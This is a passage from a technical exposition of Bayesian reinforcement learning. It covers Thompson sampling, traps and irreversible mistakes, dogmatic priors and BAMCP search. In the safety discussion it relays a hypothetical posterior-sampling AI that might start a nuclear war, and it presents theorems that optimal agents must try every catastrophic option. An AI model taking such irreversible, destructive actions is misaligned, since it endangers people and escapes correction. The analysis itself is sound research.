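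The proof relies on the posterior eventually converging. After that, the hypotheses that still have noticeable weight must make nearly the same predictions about what the agent will see, since otherwise new observations would keep changing their weights. The agent also has a real chance of following any of these hypotheses' optimal policies, so their predictions must nearly match for those policies too. Whichever of these hypotheses the agent draws, the policy that is optimal for it is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment.

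For total regret to grow more slowly than time, the environment must also be recoverable. To define this, we compare two agents. One acts optimally from the start, and the other follows any policy π, however bad, until step t and then switches to acting optimally. Let V*(hₜ) be the highest value that an agent can reach after the history hₜ. The environment is recoverable if

max over π of | E[V*(hₜ) after acting optimally] − E[V*(hₜ) after following π] | → 0 as t → ∞

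(strictly, a supremum instead of a maximum). In the Heaven-and-Hell problem, the difference is always 1, so the environment isn't recoverable.

With a fixed discount factor, an environment may not be recoverable even if it has an exit from Hell. If leaving takes one round, a bad policy can still be in Hell at step t, however large t is, so the difference in value stays at 1 − γ, or 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Leike and colleagues therefore also consider agents that become more patient over time. For example, if the reward at step t has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the agent looks about 600 steps ahead at step 10,000 and about 6,000 steps ahead at step 1,000,000, so a fixed delay matters less and less. When the effective horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent can't see the state directly.

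In a recoverable environment, Thompson sampling's average regret per step tends to zero if the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think a general rate is probably impossible to give with so few assumptions about the environments.

### Mistakes that become rare but never stop

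Convergence in mean is weaker than almost sure convergence, which requires the agent's shortfall to tend to zero on every history except a set with probability zero. Leike and colleagues give an example where almost sure convergence fails.

Suppose an agent can stay at home and earn 0.5 per round, or leave to try a locked door that might have a larger reward behind it. Under hypothesis k, the door unlocks at step k. Under one further hypothesis, which is true, it never unlocks. Finding the door locked at step 100 rules out hypotheses 1 to 100, but the agent still doesn't know whether the door will unlock later.

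The agent therefore always has new reasons to check. Each check leaves less weight on the remaining hypotheses, so the checks become rarer, but with probability 1 they never stop. Whenever the agent sets out for the door, it would do better to turn back halfway, but it is committed to the policy it has drawn. At the halfway point, its value is at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the optimum, which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9. The expected shortfall at step t tends to zero because such trips become unlikely, but the actual shortfall returns to at least 0.045 infinitely often.

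### When Thompson sampling explores badly

Thompson sampling can do much worse than the Bayes-optimal policy even when there is a bound on how its regret grows. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with k ordinary actions, one of which always pays 1 while the rest pay 0. Another, special action pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the action that pays 1. It never pays more than 0.5, but playing it once reveals θ.

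Thompson sampling never plays the special action, just as it would never read the label in the earlier example. It tries the ordinary actions one by one. With 1,000 of them, it fails 499.5 times on average before finding the good one. An agent that begins with the special action loses less than one round's reward.

Russo and Van Roy proposed an alternative in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), where the agent chooses its actions to minimize the information ratio. In this example, the ratio is about 126 for guessing an ordinary action and 0.14 for playing the special one, so the agent plays the special action. The method also did better than Thompson sampling in their experiments on more ordinary bandit problems, but it has to estimate how much information each action would provide.

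Thompson sampling can also explore too much. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit where one arm is known to pay 1 − ε, and exactly one of n other arms pays 1 while the rest pay 0. Thompson sampling searches for the arm that pays 1 because the known arm is never the best, even when ε is so small that searching loses more reward than it gains. With n = 100, ε = 0.005 and 100 rounds, it earns about 50 less on average than always playing the best arm would, while an agent that always plays the known arm earns only 0.5 less.

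### When the posterior is only approximate

Computing the posterior exactly is easy for an explicit list of hypotheses, but for more complicated priors there may be no practical way to sample from it exactly. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists several approximate methods. Some, such as Langevin and Metropolis–Hastings sampling, start from one hypothesis and repeatedly change it at random, favouring more probable hypotheses. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution close to it.

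With an approximate posterior, the sampled environment no longer has the same distribution as the true one, so the first part of the regret in the proof above doesn't average to zero. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) explains that a proof must then limit the model's error at the true optimum as well as at the option the agent chooses. The error at the true optimum is harder to limit, because the agent may rarely try that option and so have little data about it.

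*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) showed that even a small error can make regret grow in proportion to time if the error never goes away. The paper measures errors with α-divergences, a family of distances that includes two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence between distributions P and Q is the average of ln(P/Q) under P, so its value depends on which distribution is P, and the two versions allow different mistakes.

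Suppose the exact posterior is certain that arm 1 is better than arm 2, but the approximation gives arm 2 a 1% probability of being better. With the exact posterior as P, the divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. A limit on this divergence can therefore allow the agent to play the worse arm in 1% of rounds forever.

Now suppose that the exact posterior gives arm 1 a 1% chance of being better, and the approximation gives it no chance. With the approximation as P, the divergence is again about 0.01, but the agent never plays arm 1. If arm 2's rewards give no information about which arm is better, the posterior never changes, so an agent that is wrong about arm 1 never learns that it is wrong.

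Phan and colleagues also simulated both kinds of error, using a prior that favoured the worse of two arms. They ran each method 1,000 times for 100 rounds. A posterior 4.5 times its proper width made the agent explore too much, and one 0.3 times its proper width often left the agent stuck with the worse arm. Both errors led to higher regret than exact Thompson sampling.

One solution is to control both kinds of error. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) assumes that two α-divergences are bounded and obtains regret bounds for linear bandits that don't depend on the approximation method.

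Some algorithms deliberately use a posterior that is too wide so that they explore enough in every environment. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) studies a version that gives each observation a fraction of its normal weight. With d features and a fraction of 1/d, this version has worst-case regret of order d^(3/2)√T log T. Russo and Van Roy's earlier bound for ordinary Thompson sampling is smaller by a factor of √d, but it holds only on average over the prior. The 2026 paper also gives a lower bound showing that this class of algorithms cannot avoid the factor of d^(3/2).

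Phan and colleagues found a simpler remedy for agents that explore too little. In round t, the agent plays a random arm with probability pₜ, where pₜ tends to zero but the sum of all the pₜ is infinite. With pₜ = 1/t, for example, it makes about ten random choices in the first 10,000 rounds. The random choices eventually make the exact posterior certain of which arm is best. If the error is a KL divergence with the approximation as P, a bound on the error forces the approximation to agree, so the average regret tends to zero. The remedy doesn't work for the opposite version of KL, because a bound on that version still allows the agent to keep playing a bad arm when the exact posterior is certain. The remedy also requires every arm to be safe to try.

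## Is Thompson sampling safe when some mistakes cannot be undone?

A Thompson sampler tests a hypothesis by acting as if it were true. If the hypothesis is wrong but the agent can recover, it loses a little reward and learns something. If it can't recover, it may lose nearly all its future reward, and it learns of the mistake too late for the information to be useful.

### The bridge

Suppose an agent is on a path that gives a reward of 0.9 per step forever. It can leave the path by crossing a bridge, but it can't return. With probability 0.1, the bridge is good and leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. Otherwise, it is bad and leads to a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't learn anything about the bridge without crossing it.

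Crossing has an expected value of 0.1, so the Bayes-optimal agent stays on the path and gets 0.9. An agent that knew which kind of bridge it faced would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, so staying has a Bayesian regret of only 0.01.

A Thompson sampler draws "the bridge is good" with probability 0.1, and then crosses because crossing is optimal under that hypothesis. If it draws "the bridge is bad", it stays on the path. Both hypotheses predict the same observations there, so its posterior doesn't change and the next draw also has a 0.1 chance of making it cross. The probability that it is still on the path after n draws is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after 10 draws and 10% after 22. It is certain to cross eventually, and the bridge is good with probability only 0.1, so its value tends to 0.1 as γ tends to 1.

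Keeping each draw for longer only postpones the crossing. With γ = 0.99, the agent's value is 0.17 if it makes a new draw at every step and 0.78 if it makes one every 100 steps. The longer interval helps because the agent makes few draws before discounting makes later rewards unimportant. But a more patient agent, with γ = 0.9999 and the same 100-step episodes, again has a value of only 0.17. The agent could avoid this by making very few draws however patient it is, but then it would also learn very little in environments where mistakes are harmless.

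The prior in this example isn't learnable, since no agent's regret can fall below 0.01. We can make it learnable by adding a sign that shows whether the bridge is good. Reading the sign takes one step, which earns no reward. The Bayes-optimal agent reads it and its regret tends to zero, but the Thompson sampler never reads it, just as it would never read the label in the earlier example, and its value still tends to 0.1.

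### How much risk each draw carries

Thompson sampling does have one safety property. At each draw, the probability that the agent adopts a plan equals the total weight it gives to the hypotheses under which that plan is optimal. An agent that is almost certain a plan would be disastrous is therefore very unlikely to adopt it at any particular draw. If the agent has ruled out every hypothesis under which the plan is optimal, it never adopts it.

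The risk adds up over many draws. Let qₙ be the weight, at the nth draw, of the hypotheses that recommend the dangerous plan. The probability that the agent adopts the plan at some point in the first N draws is at most

q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N

because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. (If the weights depend on chance observations, the bound uses their expected values.)

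In the bridge example, every qₙ is 0.1 until the agent crosses. The sum reaches 1 after ten draws, and the bound is uninformative from then on. If qₙ instead halves with every draw, the sum is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which never exceeds 0.2. The probability that the agent ever crosses is then about 0.19.

The weight can shrink like this only if the agent learns something while behaving safely. Suppose a light appears on the far bank during half of all episodes if the bridge is good, and never if it is bad. Each episode without a light halves the odds that the bridge is good. If the bridge is bad, the agent soon becomes nearly certain that it is, and the total risk stays close to 0.2. Without the light or some other clue, the path looks the same whether the bridge is good or bad, so taking it doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

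A small initial weight isn't enough by itself to keep the agent safe. If the agent gives a weight of only 0.001 to the hypothesis that the bridge is good, and nothing on the path changes this weight, it has a 50% chance of crossing within 693 draws. At one draw a day, that is less than two years.

The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor raised this objection in a 2018 discussion with Kosoy. Suppose an AI system that uses posterior sampling assigns a 5% probability to a nuclear war being good, perhaps because it would destroy other dangerous technologies for a long time. The system would then have a 5% chance of starting one in each learning period. After 14 periods, it would more likely than not have done so.

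Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, because its initial cautious policy loses value much faster if that hypothesis is true. She suggested that someone might be able to formalise this idea. But ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't discard hypotheses for this reason. If the bridge is good, an agent on the path gets 0.1 less per step than it could have, but it never observes this loss, so the loss isn't evidence. Kosoy's reply therefore works only if safe behaviour is informative or the agent chooses hypotheses in a different way.

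### Agents that try everything

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in the bridge example too, by the theorem of Leike and colleagues in the previous section. An agent that has crossed a bad bridge gets 0, but no agent could get more from there, so its shortfall is zero. The Bayes-optimal agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because it stays on the path and gets 0.9 forever, even if the bridge is good and it could get 1 by crossing.

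| Agent | Long-run value if the bridge is good | Long-run value if it is bad | Average under the prior | Asymptotically optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) acknowledged this weakness when it defined the standard. Under its definition, an agent counts as optimal even if it deliberately walks into a "hell" that it can't leave. Leike and colleagues also warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. They write that the agent has to explore all of them, because any trap might contain hidden treasure.

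Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent can't rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall tends to zero with probability 1 in each of these environments. They also assume that the true environment contains no Heaven, which means that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1.

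The theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed k-step plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or permanently unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state incapacitated.

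The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to try some plan but tries it only three times. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one except that a fourth try leads to a reward of 1 forever.
2. The agent never makes the fourth try, so it sees the same things and behaves in the same way in both environments. In the second one, it could get a value of 1 by trying once more, but its actual value stays below 1 because there is no Heaven in the true environment. Its shortfall therefore doesn't tend to zero, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.
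3. The same argument works for any finite number of tries, so the agent must try the plan infinitely often. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance that it survives 459 tries is below 1%, and the chance that it survives forever is zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the average shortfall over time tend to zero. The event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible, which means opportunities may continue but take up a share of the agent's time that tends to zero.

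Cohen and colleagues count Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues proved only that it is optimal in mean and explicitly left open whether it is also weakly optimal. In any case, Cohen and colleagues add, Thompson sampling tries everything, even if there is a Heaven. Roughly, this is because the hypothesis "one more try leads to Heaven" makes the same predictions as the truth until the agent makes that try, so the ratio between their weights stays fixed. The true hypothesis keeps a substantial weight, so the false one does too, and the agent eventually draws it.

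This argument applies only if the prior contains such hypotheses. When the prior is a short list of hypotheses, a Thompson sampler adopts only plans that are optimal under at least one of them. If none of those plans involves crossing the bridge, the agent never crosses it.

At least one known agent can satisfy the strong version of the theorem's premise, strong asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount function. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, an agent which explores at random and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon is bounded, as it is with a constant discount factor. In that case the theorem applies to Inq, which therefore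 ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for recoverable environments fall into traps if there are any. The theorem goes further because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret. To meet it, an agent only has to do well eventually, from whatever situation it is in.

The theorem sets no time limit, so it is compatible with an agent that survives for a billion years. Becoming unable to destroy oneself can also be harmless. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. But removing every means of self-destruction from a person or an autopilot would also remove much of their ordinary ability.

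As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it very unlikely that he could fly and never tried, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

### Agents that stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent can make the opposite mistake of giving up on a good option forever. The most studied example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment. No computer can run it exactly, but it is useful for studying what Bayes-optimality implies when the agent rules out no computable environment in advance.

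Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau proved that it isn't in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and extended the result to any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

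In a small example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, 1/12 to it giving 1 from step 1, and ever smaller probabilities to later steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

Exploring is worthwhile at the start. Trying action 1 once and then keeping the better action has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

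Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every hypothesis under which the action would have started to pay by then, so the weight on "it never pays" rises to 102/103. Another try would have a value of at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. Playing action 0 provides no evidence about action 1, so this calculation never changes, and the agent never tries action 1 again. The same reasoning applies to a failure at any point from step 9 onwards. If action 1 actually starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent gets half of what it could have had for the rest of time.

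The Thompson sampler described earlier faced almost the same situation, with a locked door that might open later. It never stopped checking the door, though it checked less and less often. If each check carried a small fixed risk of death, the Thompson sampler would eventually die, while the Bayes-optimal agent would probably survive. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

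### Priors that forbid exploration

In that example, the agent at least explores at the beginning. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a Bayes-optimal agent with the wrong prior may never explore, even if the prior gives every computable environment a positive weight. They call such a prior dogmatic.

The construction starts with any computable policy π, however foolish, and any prior over all computable environments. It adds an environment that matches the original prior's predictions as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new environment gets a weight of 1/(1 + ε), and the original environments share the remaining ε/(1 + ε) in their old proportions.

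With ε = 0.01, the threatening environment has a weight of about 0.990. If the agent disobeys, it can get a reward only if the threat is false, so disobeying has a value of at most 0.0099. The agent therefore obeys π if obeying has an expected value above 0.01. Both parts of the prior predict the same rewards and observations as long as the agent follows π, so obeying gives it no evidence about the threat, and the weight of about 0.990 never changes.

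A Bayes-optimal agent with a dogmatic prior can do worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent must predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. A Bayes-optimal agent that is dogmatic about π also gets a third of them right, while an agent that guesses by tossing a coin would get about half. In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any arm with a nonzero average reward.

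This is worrying because the dogmatic prior doesn't exclude any environment, and each one keeps about 1% of its original weight. If an agent only made predictions, a change of this size would cause a limited number of extra errors before the data corrected it. But an agent that chooses actions also chooses which data it sees, so it may never see what would correct its prior.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a dogmatic prior slightly differently. It gives each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent obeys π but sends the agent to Hell if it disobeys. The prior gives the twin much more weight than the original. In both versions, the agent disobeys only if it expects almost no reward from obeying, because it then has little to lose.

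Leike and Hutter stress that these results apply to Bayesian agents in general, not only to AIXI. One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, because later punishment doesn't deter it. Bayes-optimal agents also learn to act optimally if their effective horizon grows without limit and every hypothesis is an ergodic MDP, where the agent can always get back to any state. None of these hypotheses contains a Hell that could deter the agent.

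Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic priors as unnatural, but they report that attempts to define a "natural" prior over all computable environments have failed. Less extreme priors can also cause problems. Kosoy calls the general problem "Bayesian paranoia". If an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm would send it to Hell, it never lifts the arm and so never learns otherwise.

The less the agent could gain by lifting its arm, the smaller the probability of Hell needed to deter it. For example, keeping the arm down might yield a reward of 0.9 forever, while lifting it leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to Hell, where the reward is always 0. The agent is then deterred only if it gives Hell a probability above 10%. If the better outcome of lifting the arm yields only 0.901, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough.

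*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration to AIXI, for example through Thompson sampling, can alleviate the problem. With the dogmatic prior above, a Thompson sampler would draw one of the original environments about once in 100 draws, and would disobey π if a different action were optimal in that environment. Disobeying is good if the threat is false, but sends the agent to Hell if it is true. The two cases look identical until the agent disobeys, so no method of exploring or learning can do the right thing in both. The outcome depends on whether there was a good reason for the prior to give the threat so much weight.

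### Is low regret or Bayes-optimality the right standard?

Taylor and Kosoy disagreed about what a theory of intelligent agents should require, given these problems. Kosoy wanted agents whose regret vanishes, at least in some broad class of environments. Traps make this impossible in general, so she looked for assumptions about the world that would make it possible.

Kosoy suggested that people avoid traps mainly because they live in a fairly favourable environment, where one person or a small group can't easily ruin things for everyone. Taylor replied that people also avoid traps by thinking, and gave as examples nuclear deterrence and the restrictions on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Kosoy agreed that no one should test theories by starting nuclear wars. But she said that, as far as she knew, governments acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent, so the CFC case is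 a poor guide to dangers that people have to get right the first time. She wanted to know what kind of environment allows an agent to learn enough about a trap before reaching it.

Kosoy then proposed a test case that adds a deadline to the earlier Heaven-and-Hell problem. The agent faces two buttons, one leading to Heaven and the other to Hell, and it goes to Hell if it presses neither within a minute. No learnable prior can include both possible assignments of the buttons, and Kosoy asked what assumption could rule one out.

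Taylor answered that we shouldn't rule out either. She thought we should instead stop requiring an agent to do well in every environment, and have it maximise expected value under a fixed prior, as AIXI does.

The first of Kosoy's two main objections was about computation. She suspected that fast algorithms could get close to Bayes-optimal for some learnable priors, with PSRL as the simple example, but not in general. The hardness results described earlier support her suspicion about the general case. But they also apply to some learnable priors, so considering only learnable priors doesn't by itself make good planning feasible.

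Kosoy's second objection was that Bayes-optimality doesn't explain why intelligence works. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over its prior, but this doesn't guarantee that it does well in the world it is actually in, and a paranoid agent may do terribly there. She argued that some optimism has a good track record. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress.

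Taylor responded that evolution had tried many priors and kept those that worked, so it is no coincidence that animals have suitable ones. But she agreed that we need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe, and that Bayesian theory doesn't explain this.

Unlike the asymptotic optimality that Cohen and colleagues criticise, Kosoy's standard measures regret from the beginning, as γ tends to 1, so everything an agent loses by falling into a trap counts. In the bridge example, Thompson sampling's regret tends to 0.91 − 0.1 = 0.81, so it fails her standard as clearly as it fails Taylor's. She and Taylor disagree about what to do with priors like this one, where even the best possible agent's regret doesn't tend to 0. Taylor objected to the idea that an algorithm that works only in environments where agents can learn about traps in time would be safe to use in ours, though she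 didn't object to studying those environments.

### What counts as one hypothesis?

Kosoy herself raised a problem with any standard based on regret. Whether an action is a trap depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. Suppose a fair coin inside the panel decides which button leads to Heaven. There is now one environment instead of two, and each button has an expected value of 0.5. Even an agent that knows this environment perfectly can't predict the coin, so it can't do better than 0.5. Regret is therefore zero whichever button the agent presses, and neither button is a trap.

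An agent that gives each version of the panel a probability of 0.5 expects the same results from each button as before. But its unavoidable regret has fallen from 0.5 to zero, only because we now describe the uncertainty as chance in the world instead of ignorance in the agent.

Thompson sampling also depends on this choice. We can rewrite the bridge example as a single hypothesis in which the bridge turns out to be good with probability 0.1 when the agent crosses it. The optimal policy for this hypothesis is to stay on the path. A Thompson sampler now always draws this hypothesis, so it stays on the path forever and gets 0.9 instead of 0.1.

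Leike and colleagues use the same idea to show that Thompson sampling can be nearly Bayes-optimal. They add the average of the whole prior to the list of hypotheses as one more environment. If this environment has a weight close to 1, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy most of the time.

However, the improvement may not last. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.99 to the combined hypothesis, 0.009 to "the bridge is bad" and 0.001 to "the bridge is good". Its overall probability that the bridge is good is still 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.1, and the Bayes-optimal policy is still to stay. But the Thompson sampler has a 0.001 chance of crossing at each draw, and nothing it observes on the path reduces that chance. After 693 draws, it is more likely than not to have crossed, and as γ tends to 1, its value again tends to 0.1.

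## How do search and bonus methods approximate Bayes-optimal planning?

An agent using Thompson sampling never reads the sign by the bridge because its planning ignores future learning. Two other families of algorithms are designed to account for future learning without solving the whole Bayes-adaptive MDP. Search methods explore part of the tree of possible histories before each action. Bonus methods plan in the expected MDP, which takes little computation, but raise the value of unfamiliar actions above what the data suggest.

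### One sampled environment per simulation

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced a search method called BAMCP, short for Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning. Before each real action, the agent simulates many possible futures and stores the results in a tree, where each node is a history. One simulation works like this:

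1. Draw one MDP from the current posterior and use it for the whole simulation.
2. At each history already in the tree, choose the action with the highest score (defined below). The sampled MDP generates the next state, which leads to a longer history.
3. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree yet, add it, then continue to a fixed depth with a simple "rollout" policy.
4. Use the total discounted reward to update the average for every action taken along the way.

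When the search time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root, updates its posterior on what actually happens, and searches again.

The score comes from UCT, a search rule that became well known through computer Go. It is

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the action's average reward so far, n is the number of simulations that tried it after this history, N is the number that reached this history, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and 100 simulations have reached a history. One action has an average of 0.6 over 80 tries and the other has 0.5 over 20. Their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the next simulation tries the second action. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising actions but keeps checking the others.

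Sampling a complete MDP can be slow, so BAMCP generates only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs. Guez and colleagues report that this made the search 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states.

### Learning inside the tree

In BAMCP, the simulations that reach each history use the hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weights, even though BAMCP never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. Take the earlier example, where two hypotheses have weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and give a transition probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Out of 1,000 simulations that take the relevant action, about 400 use hypothesis 1, and about 360 of those make the transition. About 600 use hypothesis 2, and about 180 of those make the transition. So about 540 simulations reach the new history, and two thirds of them use hypothesis 1, which is the posterior weight that Bayes' rule gives.

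This works because the search chooses actions based only on the history, not on which MDP it has drawn. Thompson sampling also draws one MDP at a time, but it finds the best policy for each draw separately, whereas BAMCP has to find one policy that does well across all the draws.

In the bridge example, about 10% of the simulations that cross the bridge return a reward of 1 and the rest return 0, so crossing averages about 0.1. Staying on the path gets 0.9. If there is a sign, reading it splits the search tree into two branches. The bridge is good in every simulation where the sign says "good", so the search can learn to cross in that branch and to stay on the path in the "bad" branch. With γ = 0.999, reading the sign is worth 0.999 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.909, and a long enough search will choose it.

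Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's value estimate converges to the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows, up to a small error from cutting simulations off at a fixed depth. The theorem requires a suitable c, such as one above 20 when rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.95. The experiments used c = 3. The theorem gives no bound on how many simulations are needed for a good decision. If a polynomial number were always enough, BAMCP would be a fast algorithm for the formula games with traps, which would contradict the earlier hardness results under the usual assumptions.

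### Experiments with BAMCP

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with BFS3, BEB and SBOSS on four standard problems, allowing each method between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds of planning per step. BFS3 is another search method and BEB is a bonus method, both described below. SBOSS combines several sampled MDPs into one optimistic MDP. The table shows each method's average total reward with the best settings found for it.

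| Problem | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | BEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 387.6 | 382.2 | 371.5 | 386 |
| Grid, 5 × 5 | 72.9 | 66 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| Grid, 10 × 10 | 32.7 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 10 |
| Maze, 264 states | 965.2 | 240.9 | 671.3 | 184.6 |

BAMCP had the highest average on each of the four problems, though its lead on the smallest was slight. In the maze, the next-best score was 818, a published result for an older method.

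They also tested BAMCP on an infinite grid where every row and column has its own unknown tendency to contain rewards. Finding a reward in one cell therefore gives information about infinitely many others. BAMCP collected more reward when it had more time to plan, and less when its prior had the rows and columns swapped.

These problems test whether an agent explores efficiently, but the penalties for exploring are small. In their 2014 paper, Guez and colleagues used a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, 51.8% of them edible, to create a problem with large penalties for mistakes. The agent sees the attributes of one mushroom at a time, such as its colour and smell, and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15, and ignoring a mushroom gives 0. Eating every mushroom would give an average reward of about −4.6.

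BAMCP earned a positive return on average, even when it started without any labelled mushrooms and used a statistical model that didn't match how the data arose. Thompson sampling did worse with the same model, whether it started with 0, 5 or 15 labelled mushrooms. PSRL, a version of Thompson sampling that kept each sampled model for longer, did even worse.

A second experiment with artificial data helps explain the difference. At each stage, the agent can try up to three options, whose rewards are equally likely to be 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, or move on and get 0. An untried option loses 0.8 on average, so trying it makes sense only if the result is useful later. But Thompson sampling draws a possible reward for each untried option and tries an option if its draw is positive. Each draw has a 2/5 chance of being positive, so with three untried options, at least one draw is positive with probability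 1 − (3/5)³ = 78%. When the stages had little in common, BAMCP skipped most of them and ended up close to 0, while Thompson sampling kept losing reward.

Poisonous mushrooms are expensive, but they aren't traps, because the agent can make good choices afterwards.

### When the search is too short

The combination lock described earlier is also hard for search. If an agent has to choose correctly between two actions 30 times in a row before it gets any reward, only one of about 1.07 billion sequences works, and a search with 10,000 simulations will almost certainly miss it.

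The search can take even longer if the early rewards are misleading. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a tree of depth D where UCT's loss before it settles on the best branch is at least

exp(exp(… exp(1) …))

with D − 1 exponentials nested inside each other. Roughly, this is because UCT gives a branch that looks worse only about ln N of its N simulations. If the best branch looks worse at every level, it gets the logarithm of the logarithm, and so on. Ignoring constants, a million simulations at the top become 14 one level down and about 3 at the level below that.

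*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) cites a 2014 work by Munos for the warning that direct approximations to Bayes-optimal planning can fail exponentially badly if they get less computation than they need. An agent with half the necessary computing time may therefore get less than half the benefit.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that these worst cases don't explain why UCT does well in games like Go, where programs have time for only a limited number of simulations. But UCT's good results in Go are only weak evidence of how it would handle rare dangers in a poorly understood environment.

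BAMCP can also overlook a danger because it never samples the hypothesis that contains it. If a hypothesis has a weight of 0.01, the probability that 100 independent root samples all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Suppose a path gives a reward of 0.995 per step forever, and a bridge leads to 1 per step with probability 0.99 and to Hell with probability 0.01. The Bayes-optimal agent stays on the path, because crossing is worth only 0.99 per step on average. But if none of the 100 samples contains a bad bridge, a search that evaluates them correctly will value crossing at 1 and choose it. An agent that draws 100 new samples at every step is about 99% likely to cross within ten steps.

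With 459 samples, the chance of missing the danger altogether falls to 1%. But the agent also has to estimate how likely the danger is. About ten of 1,000 samples should contain a bad bridge, but there is a 3% chance that four or fewer do, in which case crossing still looks better than staying.

In this example the mistake lowers the agent's expected value by only 0.005. In general, ignoring a hypothesis of weight w when planning lowers expected value by at most w, since values lie between 0 and 1. But the losses can add up over many decisions. Suppose an agent meets 100 shortcuts, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to Hell and a benefit too small to justify the risk. If it plans once at each shortcut, with a 37% chance of overlooking the danger each time, its chance of ending up in Hell is about 31%.

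When the prior is an explicit list of hypotheses, we can avoid this problem by simulating each one equally often and weighting the results by the posterior. The search then can't miss a hypothesis by chance, but it can still miss the action sequence that leads to the danger.

### Searching with upper and lower bounds

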